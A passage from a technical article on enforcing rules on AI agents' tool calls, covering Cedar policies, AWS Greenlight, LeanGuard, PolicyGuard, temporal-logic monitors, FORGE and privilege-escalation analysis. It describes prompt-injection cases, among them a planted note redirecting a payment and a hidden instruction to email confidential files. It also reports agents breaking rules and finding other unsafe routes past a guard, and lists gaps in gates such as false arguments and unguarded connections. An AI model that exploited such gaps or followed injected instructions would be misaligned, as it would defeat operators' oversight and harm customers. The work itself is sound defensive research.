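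When a team attaches policies, the solver examines the whole set together. In one of AWS's examples, the first policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and the second forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. With *t* for the customer's tier and *m* for the amount in dollars, they are

Permit: *t* = Gold ∧ *m* < 100

Forbid: (*t* = Gold ∨ *t* = Platinum) ∧ *m* < 500.

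Every request that satisfies the permit also satisfies the forbid, and a forbid overrides a permit, so the permit has no effect. The gateway rejects the attachment and returns a description of the problem. This check doesn't require a description of what the shop wanted, because hardly anyone would intentionally write a permit that can never apply. The solver also flags policies that permit every use of a tool, such as an AWS example that accepts any order with a quantity of at least 100 or less than 100.

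### A question about every possible refund

A company's own limits are different, because someone has to state them. Consider a shop that wants a person to approve any refund of $500 or more, so its agent must never pay one. Its gateway has two permits, both adapted from AWS's examples:

- Anyone may receive a refund under $500.
- A customer whose tier is Gold and Platinum may receive a refund of up to $1,000.

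The second permit contains a mistake, since no customer has two tiers. The solver reports that it can never apply, and a developer changes "and" to "or". The gateway now allows a refund when

*m* < 500 ∨ ((*t* = Gold ∨ *t* = Platinum) ∧ *m* ≤ 1000).

To check the shop's limit, the developer adds the violation, *m* ≥ 500, as a further condition. This contradicts the first alternative but not the second, which leaves

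(*t* = Gold ∨ *t* = Platinum) ∧ 500 ≤ *m* ≤ 1000.

The solver returns a counterexample, such as a Gold customer and a refund of $500. Before the developer corrected the mistake, the same query was unsatisfiable because the faulty permit allowed nothing. The correction was sensible but broke the limit, which is a good reason to repeat the query after every change.

If the shop adds a policy that forbids refunds of $500 or more, the query becomes unsatisfiable again. No single call through the gateway can then refund $500 or more, whatever the model outputs. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it still holds if the shop switches to a different one.

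Another query can check whether the gateway allows a negative refund. It does, because −1 is less than 500. The tool might then reject the amount or charge the customer. People tend to read "under $500" as "between $0 and $500", so a hand-written test could easily miss negative amounts.

These proofs cover one call at a time. Two refunds of $400 would both pass, although together they exceed the limit. AWS has since added a second policy language, Dogwood, for rules about what happened earlier in a session. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of keeping a running total under a budget. According to InfoQ (2026), the service looks up the history and adds the result to the context before Cedar decides, so the decision is still an evaluation. AWS's *Temporal policies* says that a company can also run these policies in a log-only mode first to see what they would block.

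### Greenlight

On 1 December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a service in preview that does more of this work at design time. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. A solver then looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight sends the approved policies to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow airline policies.

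Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). For example, permission to read customer records and permission to send messages to any address may be harmless separately, but an agent with both could leak the records.

AWS justifies the service by arguing that nobody can test every situation an agent will meet when it does thousands of tasks a day. A proof is valuable because it covers every scenario in the solver's description at once, though it covers nothing that the description leaves out. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) misleadingly reports that if a policy holds in one scenario, a company can trust it in all of them.

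AWS's documentation describes some of what the analysis leaves out. The analyst Frank Dickson discusses that documentation in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling, and some questions remain undecided. The permission check applies only to the gateway that the customer names, and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another one.

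This last gap could make the others irrelevant. If the shop's agent also has a direct connection to the payment system, the proof about $500 refunds is still correct, but the agent can use that connection to pay any amount.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that closes such gaps with hardware. Omega is designed on the assumption that even the cloud provider may be hostile, so it runs agents inside a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the provider. The agents have the lowest of three privilege levels, and the software that checks their calls against the user's policy runs one level higher, so an attacker who takes over an agent can't alter the check. The same software intercepts messages between agents and records each decision in a log where tampering can be detected. These measures make the policy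 hard to get around, but they don't correct a policy that allows too much.

### Which inputs to trust

A gate also depends on the values in the request. The model can't alter the login token, which is digitally signed, but it writes the tool's arguments itself. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), AWS also previewed separate identities for individual agents in December 2026.

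Some arguments are safe to check even though the model wrote them, because they are instructions to the tool. If the model writes a refund amount of 430, the gate checks 430 and the tool pays $430. The model can't make the gate check one amount and the tool pay another.

Other arguments are claims about the world that can be false. One of AWS's example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. It takes the current time from the system but the order date from the tool call. If a customer falsely tells the model that an old order is from last week, the model may put last week's date in the call, and the policy won't block the refund. The gate can reject a date outside the permitted range, but it can't detect a false date within that range. The policy is reliable only if the refund tool checks the date against the order record or some other trusted component supplies the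 date.

The schema can also make the airline's 24-hour rule impossible to write. If the cancellation tool takes only a reservation number, the schema generated from its description has no field for the booking time. Adding the time as an argument would rely on the model to supply it, so the gate should instead take the reservation number from the call and look up the booking time itself.

Dogwood policies can also use scores from other services, such as an estimate of how likely a message is to contain an attack. A model can't write its own score, but the classifier that produces the score can be wrong, so a policy that depends on the score is only as reliable as the classifier. A solver could prove that the gate blocks every call with a score above some threshold, but not that every attack gets a score that high.

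### LeanGuard's admission rule

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks up its own facts. They wrote it in Lean, the language AWS used for its model of Cedar. When an agent proposes a call, an adapter takes a snapshot of the database and extracts the facts the policy needs. LeanGuard treats everything in the call as untrusted.

A policy consists of permits *P*, requirements *R* and forbids *F*. Counting only the rules that apply to the call, LeanGuard allows it exactly when

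(*P*₁ ∨ *P*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*R*₁ ∧ *R*₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors.

Permits and forbids work as they do in Cedar. A requirement is an extra condition that every call it applies to must meet. For example, a requirement for cancellations could be that the booking is at most 24 hours old, based on the booking time in the reservation record.

The "no errors" condition prevents an error from cancelling a denial, which can happen in both Rego and Cedar. If the reservation record is missing, LeanGuard can't evaluate the requirement, so it denies the cancellation. But technical faults also block calls. In the experiments, a problem with the precision of prices blocked 72 calls that had nothing to do with the policy.

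LeanGuard can also require the customer's consent. Sankar and colleagues give an example in which a customer is exchanging an item and an attacker has planted a note in the shop's data. In the note, the attacker claims that the customer has already approved and tells the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. An unguarded agent follows the note. LeanGuard doesn't accept text in a tool's output as evidence. It denies the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the account. Each confirmation applies only to one action with its exact arguments, and can be used only once.

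The researchers proved in Lean that the program's decisions always match a separate mathematical definition of the policy language, including its operators for rules about earlier calls. Lean checks the proofs when the policy is built, so they don't slow down individual calls. The guarantee holds only if the adapter reports the database accurately and every call that matters passes through the gate. The proof doesn't cover turning a conversation into a record of consent.

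### Thirty-three calls

To test LeanGuard, the researchers wrote policies for the three parts of τ²-bench (airline, retail and telecom). A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them. The finished policies had 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. The agents were five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, all small compared with the leading models. Each model attempted 278 tasks in three ways: with no guard, with a guard that only reported that it had blocked a call, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

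Without a guard, the models made at least 33 calls that changed data and that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of the 1,390 conversations (2%). Seventeen calls lacked a required earlier step, 14 didn't fit the current state of the data, and 3 were prohibited outright (one call had two of these faults). The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check consent after the fact. Hundreds of other calls also broke a rule but failed to run or changed nothing.

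With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran, which follows from its design as a gate that passes only allowed calls. The experiment confirms that the software behaved as proved, but the more informative results are how often the models made forbidden calls without the gate and how much the gate interfered with their work.

The 2% is much lower than the 18% to 42% of airline tasks in which He and colleagues found violations, but they also counted skipped checks that did no harm, while all 33 calls changed data.

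| Tasks completed | No guard | Guard, no explanation | Guard with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss with explanations, 1.8 percentage points, is small enough to be chance. Success rose by about 2.5 points in the airline and telecom parts of the benchmark but fell by 7.9 points in the third part, retail. In a larger run with the 4-billion-parameter model, success in retail also fell, by 11.9 points. A rule that allows only one modification per order may be part of the cause. It is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and it blocked 158 calls.

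The largest model unexpectedly did worse with explanations than without, but the explanations are probably not the cause. In 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only without explanations, no call was blocked in the run with them, so the model received no explanation. The difference may be due to chance, since each model attempted each task only once per setting and the simulated customer varies from run to run.

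Explanations helped agents recover from blocked calls. Without explanations, agents often repeated the same call, and only 5.5% of blocked actions later went through after the agent had met the missing requirement. With explanations, the share rose to 9.1%. That is still low, but many of the blocked actions had no legitimate version or needed approval that the customer never gave.

Sankar and colleagues also tried having Lean correct a blocked call, which goes beyond evaluating the policy because the program must search for arguments that would satisfy it. If an agent tries to refund an order to the wrong card, for instance, the search can try the original payment method and prove that the policy allows it. Of 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of their arguments, the search found a provably allowed correction for 88, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran it only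 on recorded calls, so nobody knows yet whether agents would benefit. An allowed correction may also not be what the customer wanted, and the only safeguard is a set of rules, written in advance, about which edits preserve the customer's intent.

### Attacks on a read-only agent

The second experiment used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Direct attacks put the harmful instruction in the request to the agent, while indirect attacks hide it in data the agent reads. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. In the same tests, the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

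Both drops occurred largely because the researchers gave the agents permission to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything. The agents therefore couldn't make fraudulent payments, but they also couldn't pay bills.

| Part of DTap | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the guard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
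| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0% | 64.3% → 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0% | 35.6% → 0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0% | 55.0% → 0% |

Telecom provides the best evidence for LeanGuard, because its legitimate tasks rarely require changes. There the guard stopped nearly all direct attacks without reducing success on legitimate tasks. The zeros for travel, finance and legal are much weaker evidence, since switching the agents off would have produced the same numbers. In the medical part, the guard blocked the registration of patients, and most later steps then failed because the patient didn't exist. This accounts for about half of the legitimate tasks that failed because of the guard. Even without the medical part, the success rate on legitimate tasks falls from 60.2% to 24.3%.

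A useful deployment would have to permit some changes, and the experiment doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed if it did. An attacker could try to get the agent to misuse the permissions it has. The confirmation rules are meant to prevent this, but no customer in these tests could give confirmation.

LeanGuard also blocked 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects. Nearly half were general shell commands, which can run almost any program on a computer. Treating a tool call as a request works when the name and arguments show what the call will do, as in "refund $430", but a shell command can run a script whose contents the gate never examines. Programming agents do much of their work through shell commands, so they are harder to control this way than an airline's service agent.

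In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard allowed no calls that changed data. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for the customer's passport details. A check on tool calls can't prevent this, because the agent can mislead a customer without calling a tool.

### When a second judge disagrees

The zero forbidden calls on τ²-bench were counted against the Lean policy, which covers only the parts of the written policy that a gate can enforce. To see how well the agents followed the whole written policy, the researchers had Qwen3.8-27B read the conversations and flag any call that broke it. It flagged calls in 9.7% of conversations without a guard, 5.6% with the guard alone and 6.5% with the guard and explanations. The difference between the two guarded results could be due to chance.

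The flagged conversations don't contradict the proof, because LeanGuard had checked and allowed every call in them. They could mean that the Lean policy lacks a rule, that the gate received false information, or that the judge was wrong. The researchers sorted all 182 flagged calls from the two guarded settings by subject:

| Subject of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| Consent, where LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation | 71 |
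| Facts that LeanGuard had and the judge did not | 37 |
| Transferring the customer to a human agent | 23 |
| The order in which the agent handled requests | 23 |
| Consent, for actions where LeanGuard requires none | 18 |
| Calls that only read data | 5 |
| Other | 5 |

The judge was probably wrong about most of the 37 calls in the second row. For example, it flagged agents for switching on roaming for customers who were abroad, because it didn't have the record of their location. It was also wrong to flag the order of requests, which the benchmark's policy doesn't regulate. The transfers show a real gap in the Lean policy, which has no rule about them even though the written policy limits when an agent may transfer a customer.

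The 71 disputes over consent are harder to settle. LeanGuard requires a confirmation that matches the exact action, and in each of these cases it had one. But the confirmations came from a separate language model that read the conversation and decided whether the customer had agreed, not from a real customer pressing a button. The model was sometimes wrong. In one case, the approval it recorded omitted a limit that the customer had set on the payment, so LeanGuard applied its rule correctly but to a false record.

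The share of guarded conversations that broke the airline's or the shop's rules could therefore be lower than 6%, because many of the judge's objections are wrong, or higher, because nobody checked the conversations it didn't flag. The judge was also one of the five models being tested, so it graded some of its own work. Still, its flags uncovered violations that a count of forbidden calls would miss, because no formal rule covered them.

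## Rules that depend on more than one call

A gate that inspects only the pending call cannot enforce the airline's rule that the agent must check for flown flights before it cancels a reservation. The cancellation call has the same name and arguments whether or not the agent has made that check, so the gate makes the same decision in both cases and is wrong in one.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, prove this in general and calculate what the missing history costs. Suppose a gate estimates the probability that a call complies with the rules, and its error is the squared difference from the truth (1 or 0). If the agent has made the check in half of all conversations, the best estimate from the call alone is 1/2, with an average error of 1/4. A gate that also sees the history makes no error. For any mix of calls *A* and histories *H*, the extra error is

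E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)],

where *p*(*H*, *A*) is the probability that the call complies, given its history. The expression measures how much this probability varies between histories that end in the same call. More computation on the call alone can't reduce it.

A rule whose verdict on a call depends on earlier or later calls is a sequence rule.

### Two allowed calls and a forbidden combination

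A company lets its agent read internal files, because staff ask for summaries, and send email to outside addresses, because staff write to suppliers. It also has a rule that nothing from a confidential file may leave the company. An employee asks the agent to summarize a supplier's document, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent then makes three calls:

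1. It reads the supplier's document.
2. It reads a confidential file.
3. It emails an outside address.

A gate without memory allows all three, since the company permits both reading and emailing. It could search the email for text from the file, but it could miss the leak if the model paraphrased or translated what it had read. To block the leak reliably, it would have to forbid reading or emailing altogether.

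Combinations of tool calls seem to cause many security problems in agents. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

### How many of the airline's rules need history

Kang and colleagues divided the airline policy from τ²-bench into 43 requirements and sorted them by hand:

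| Part of the policy | The call's arguments are enough | Needs the conversation or an earlier lookup |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | 5 |
| Booking | 7 | 6 |
| Changing a flight | 6 | 7 |
| Cancelling | 0 | 5 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 29 |

A gate that is given only the arguments therefore cannot check two thirds of the requirements, 29 in all. Fifteen of these depend on the conversation, such as the rule that the customer must say yes after the agent has listed the details. Another 10 depend on data the agent should have looked up, such as the payment methods in the customer's profile. The other 4 depend on both.

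This count overstates how many rules need a memory of past events. A gate that queries the database itself, as LeanGuard does, can treat the 10 lookups as ordinary conditions on a single request. The airline's written policy forbids cancelling a partly flown reservation, and such a gate can enforce that even if the agent never checked. The flown-check rule is a sequence rule only because it requires the agent to check first. That leaves 19 requirements, or 44%, that depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said. A few of those, such as a ban on subjective recommendations, concern the agent's messages more than its tool calls.

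Kang and colleagues built a guard, PolicyGuard, for these requirements. Before each call that changes data, a second language model reads the whole conversation and either passes the call or explains what is missing. With the guard, the share of airline tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a simpler version that left the dialogue out of the second model's input, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change.

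But the guard is a language model and can miss things. Without it, 34% of the changes GPT 5.4 made in such tasks came after the agent skipped a required lookup. With the guard, the share was still 29%. The guard worked much better with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the share fell from 15% to 4%. Ordinary software can check without error whether a lookup came before a change, because this depends only on the order of calls.

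### Deciding in advance which tools go together

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft avoid some bad combinations of calls by limiting which tools an agent may have in the same session. Each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data is (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted) and whether it can send data outside the company. When an agent requests a set of tools, the system combines their policies by taking the strictest value of each setting, so adding a tool never loosens the combined policy.

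The system has two modes. In clearance mode, every tool in a set must be cleared for the set's most sensitive data, so a Public web client can't share a session with a Confidential database. In taint mode, tools of different levels may work together, but everything they produce gets the sensitivity level of the most sensitive tool's data. If that level is Confidential or higher, the set can't include a tool that sends data outside.

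The researchers tried both modes on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The policies form 120 pairs, of which clearance mode blocked 95 (79.2%) and taint mode blocked 51 (42.5%). These percentages follow from how the researchers labelled the tools. Twelve policies cover tools that keep data inside the company, three cover Public tools that send data out, and one covers email, which handles Internal data and sends it out. The 51 pairs that taint mode blocked are the 36 that combine one of the twelve policies with one of the three, and the 15 that include email.

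Both percentages would differ at a company with different tools, and neither measures how many attacks the system stops or how much useful work it prevents. The treatment of email suggests that the system could prevent a lot of useful work, since an agent with the email tool couldn't use a tool from any other policy.

The system combines the whole set at once because checking pairs would not be enough to approve a larger set. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

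While the agent works, the system also keeps a sensitivity label for the session. Whenever the agent reads data more sensitive than the current label, the label rises to that data's level, and it never falls. In one example, an agent reads public documents, queries employees' salaries, and then tries to upload a file to an outside service. The label has risen to Confidential, so the system blocks the upload and ends the session. Neither mode would have given this agent both the database and the upload tool, so the example shows only what the label can do by itself. Unlike a check on the set of tools, the label can distinguish an agent that has read salaries from one that could but hasn't.

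### Asking about the past

A gate with a log of events can enforce more precise rules. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators about time, and its past-time operators depend only on what has already happened. *Reelay* (2026) describes a monitoring tool with four of them:

- "Previously *a*" means that *a* was true at the last step.
- "Once *a*" means that *a* has been true at some step, including the current one.
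- "Historically *a*" means that *a* has been true at every step.
- "*a* since *b*" means that *b* was true at some step and *a* has been true ever since.

The flown-check rule for a reservation *r* then becomes

cancel(*r*) → once checked(*r*).

Under this formula, a check never expires. If the agent checks a reservation, changes its flights and then cancels it, the old check still counts. A stricter rule requires that nobody has changed the reservation since the check:

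cancel(*r*) → (¬changed(*r*) since checked(*r*)).

The two formulas give different verdicts on the same log:

| Step | Event | once checked | ¬changed since checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the reservation | False | False |
| 2 | It checks for flown flights | True | True |
| 3 | It sends the customer a message | True | True |
| 4 | It changes a flight | True | False |
| 5 | It tries to cancel | True: allow | False: block |

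The gate doesn't have to reread the log at every step. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses the standard formula

*a* since *b* = *b* ∨ (*a* ∧ previously(*a* since *b*)).

At step 3, for example, the agent makes no check and no change, so the value stays true, as it was at step 2. One stored true-or-false value per reservation is enough, however long the conversation gets. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) notes that all past-time operators without time limits need only constant storage.

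These operators can't add up amounts. They can express "no refund has happened before" but not "refunds in this session total less than $500", so they would not stop two $400 refunds. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, rules about rates and totals need either a richer logic with arithmetic or a fixed limit built into the formula.

### Rules about the future

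Some rules require a later event, such as "every file that the agent opens must eventually be closed". A gate can't find a violation of such a rule while the agent is still working, because the agent may yet close the file. The software in Elkoussy and Perez's *AgentLTL* (2026) therefore checks these rules after the agent has finished. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the log and checks the rules that can be broken before the agent finishes.

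One study tested seven models on artificial procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, and measured compliance as the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied. Every model did worst on the overall order of calls. Depending on the model, runs passed 11% to 69% of the ordering checks, but 74% to 100% of the checks on arguments taken from the instructions. The tools had uninformative names and did simple arithmetic, so the models couldn't guess a sensible order from experience. An airline's agent might do better, because its tools have meaningful names.

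Elkoussy and Perez also compared two ways of responding to a violation. In the milder one, the software blocks the call and gives a warning, but lets the call through if the model repeats it. This raised compliance for five of the seven models, with the largest increase for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. In the stricter one, the software ends the run after three violations of the same rule. This lowered compliance for three models, because a model can't make up for missed steps after its run has ended. Kimi-K2.6, for example, fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

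Neither response would suit the airline's cancellations. An agent that kept trying could break the rule under the milder response, and the stricter response could stop an agent after it cancelled a reservation but before it paid the refund.

The compliance score can also be used as a training signal. After Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model on it, the model's compliance on the full set of procedures rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. Such training reduces the number of calls a gate has to block, but the gate is still needed.

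### Checking a call as the model writes it

Agent-C, described by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks a call before it leaves the model. One of its rules comes from a shop whose agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. In simplified form, for an order *o* and a customer *u*, it is

open(*o*) → once (identified(*u*) ∧ owner(*o*) = *u*).

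This rule connects the result of an earlier call with the argument of a later one and with the shop's database. A log of tool names would not be enough to check it, because the agent could identify Alice and then open Bob's order.

When the model has written a complete call, Agent-C adds it to the log, turns the log and the rules into a formula, and checks the formula with an SMT solver. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it and has the model write another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can rewind the output to the point where the call began. Commercial providers don't give the access this requires, so with their models Agent-C discards the output and prompts the model again. If the model doesn't produce a compliant call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C reports an error to the model and runs nothing. The values in the log are already known, so the solver is mostly evaluating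 one concrete history rather than reasoning about all possible ones.

Agent-C also checks the log when the agent tries to finish. If a required later step is missing, the run ends with an error. This check detects a file that the agent left open, but doesn't close the file.

On the shop and airline tasks of the original τ-bench, Agent-C raised conformance to 100% with every model, a result that follows from its design, as it did for LeanGuard. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77.4% and GPT-5 reached 83.7%. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. However, Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent broke no rule, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the agents also finished without Agent-C, but by breaking a rule.

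Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give this result their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study, but it is still a good reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked calls.

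### From a log to a graph of influence

A log shows the order of events, but not whether one influenced another. Suppose one of a company's agents reads confidential merger plans, and a minute later another agent emails a public newsletter. If both agents write to the same log, a rule against outside email after a confidential read would block the newsletter, whether or not the plans influenced it.

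FORGE, which was called PCAS in an earlier version, records influence instead. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, represent messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to every later event that it may have directly affected. The rules are in Datalog, the language of if-then rules from which Rego takes its style. A rule against leaking confidential files needs three lines, shown here in logical notation:

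secret(*e*) ← confidential(*e*)

secret(*e*) ← depends(*e*, *d*) ∧ secret(*d*)

deny(*e*) ← outside_email(*e*) ∧ secret(*e*).

In the example with the supplier's document, the first line labels the contents of the confidential file secret. The model's next message depends on those contents, and the email depends on that message, so the second line labels both secret. The third line blocks the email. Because the second line refers to itself, the label can pass through any number of events and from one agent to another. The newsletter doesn't depend on the merger plans, so FORGE allows it. Palumbo and colleagues' own version of the rule blocks an email only if untrusted text has also influenced it.

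FORGE has no access to a model's internals, so it assumes that each message depends on everything in the model's input. For a single agent with one long conversation, everything after the confidential read therefore counts as secret, and the graph adds little information beyond what is in the log. The graph is more useful when several agents work in parallel.

As with LeanGuard, the guarantee holds only if every action the policy covers passes through the gate and the recorded facts are accurate. For FORGE, those facts include the arrows, so a missing arrow can let a leak through and an extra one may block a harmless call.

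Palumbo and colleagues ran several tests:

- In a medical research system with five agents, the agents read a drug database without the required approval 40 times in 15 trials. With FORGE they never did, and they still reached the right answer in all 15 trials, which covered three questions five times each.
- On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dropped slightly.
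- On AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden instructions in tool results, successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 62.5% instead of 83.7%.

The share of legitimate tasks the agent completes on AgentDojo depends heavily on the policy. Under an older policy that blocks every important action after the agent has seen untrusted text, it completed only 33.2% of them. The better policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. Checking adds little delay, with a median decision time of less than a millisecond in the airline tests.

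The airline policy in FORGE also needs facts from the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for extra bags. Kang and colleagues point out that the published policy finds these facts by searching messages for listed keywords, so it may miss a request phrased differently, and the Datalog rules then give a precise answer based on a wrong fact.

### Actions that change the permissions

The rules so far assume that permissions stay the same while the agent works. An agent that manages cloud accounts may have tools that create roles and attach policies to them, so one call can grant a permission that the next call needs. An analyst then has to consider every possible sequence of changes to learn whether the agent could ever gain a particular permission.

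Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They describe permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, can add or remove rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

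A starting table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands ever adds that right to a cell that lacked it. Because an owner can always give rights away, "Protection in Operating Systems" suggests removing trusted subjects before checking safety. The check then covers only whether untrusted subjects could spread the right further.

Their main theorem is that this question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every system of commands and every starting table. The proof imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state. The imitation works as follows:

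- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject at the machine's position.
- Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that removes the old symbol and state and adds the new ones. If the machine moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

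The right that stands for the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for safety could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The question becomes decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. Such a command can't create a subject and give it rights in the same step, so it can't extend the simulated tape. Harrison and colleagues prove decidability by putting an upper limit on the length of the shortest command sequence that spreads a right. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the related proof about how hard this case is wrongly assumed that removing rights makes no difference. The case has little practical use because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

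Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, since the table then has only finitely many possible states. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, like the one Zelkova solves for policies with wildcards, so some cases may take impractically long.

The theorem rules out a universal method but still allows proofs about particular systems. The paper that proved it says the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. A company can also avoid much of the problem by not giving its agents tools that change permissions. FORGE's guarantee does not cover policies that let an agent change the policy itself.

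### Chains of roles at Amazon

Cloud administrators can't always remove such permissions, because somebody has to manage the accounts. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues, describes Security Invariants, a tool that AWS runs on its own new services before launch. Among other risks, the tool looks for privilege escalation, in which someone uses their permissions to obtain greater ones.

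Their example has three roles:

- R1 may take on R2.
- R2 may take on R3.
- R3 may attach policies to R1.

Someone with role R1 can take on R2, then R3, and then attach a policy that makes R1 an administrator. Each permission might look reasonable on its own.

Security Invariants splits the search into two parts. It takes a snapshot of the accounts, uses Zelkova to determine from the policies which resources can access which others, and records each allowed access as an arrow in a graph. A second program then searches the graph for dangerous patterns, such as a path from R1 back to permission to edit R1. Zelkova handles the wildcards and conditions in individual policies, so finding longer chains requires only a graph search.

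The tool avoids the undecidable question by searching a finite snapshot for known patterns instead of exploring every future state that a new policy could create. In the example, it is enough to find that R1 can edit its own permissions, regardless of what the attacker would do with them afterwards.

The tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. In a sample of 690 runs, AWS's service teams marked 7.0% of findings as not useful, mostly because another safeguard already dealt with the risk, and 0.1% of findings were wrong. These figures cover all the tool's checks, including those for missing encryption and logging. Xu and colleagues don't report how many real risks the tool missed, which matters more for security than the number of false alarms. A snapshot goes out of date as soon as a person or an agent attaches a new policy, so AWS repeats the scans.

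## Proving a whole plan compliant before it starts

A gate can block a forbidden cancellation only when the agent attempts it. By then the agent may have booked the customer a replacement flight, assuming it could cancel the old one. Some tools have irreversible effects, a risk that Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* raises at the outset.

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, tries to prove that an agent's whole plan is compliant before any tool runs, and still gates the agent's actions while it works.

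### What a plan has to contain

A person could follow the instruction "Look up the booking, make sure it can be cancelled, then cancel it", but a solver can't use it because it doesn't name the tools or define "can be cancelled". For a solver to check a plan against the airline's three rules, the plan must also state the order of the tool calls, the condition on each branch, and where each value comes from.

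A graph of tool names is enough to answer some questions. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a checker for workflows that a developer writes once, in frameworks such as LangGraph. The checker can determine whether an agent could reach a destructive tool, or skip a human review between two sensitive actions. It takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. But the graph contains no values, so it can't be used to check that a refund matches a reservation.

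In Soteria, the language model writes a new plan for each request, in a small programming language that includes values and conditions. Here is a plan for "Cancel my reservation", simplified from one in the paper:

```
LOOKUP        resv = get_reservation(id)               -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hours = hours_between(resv.booked, now)  -> CHECK_RULES
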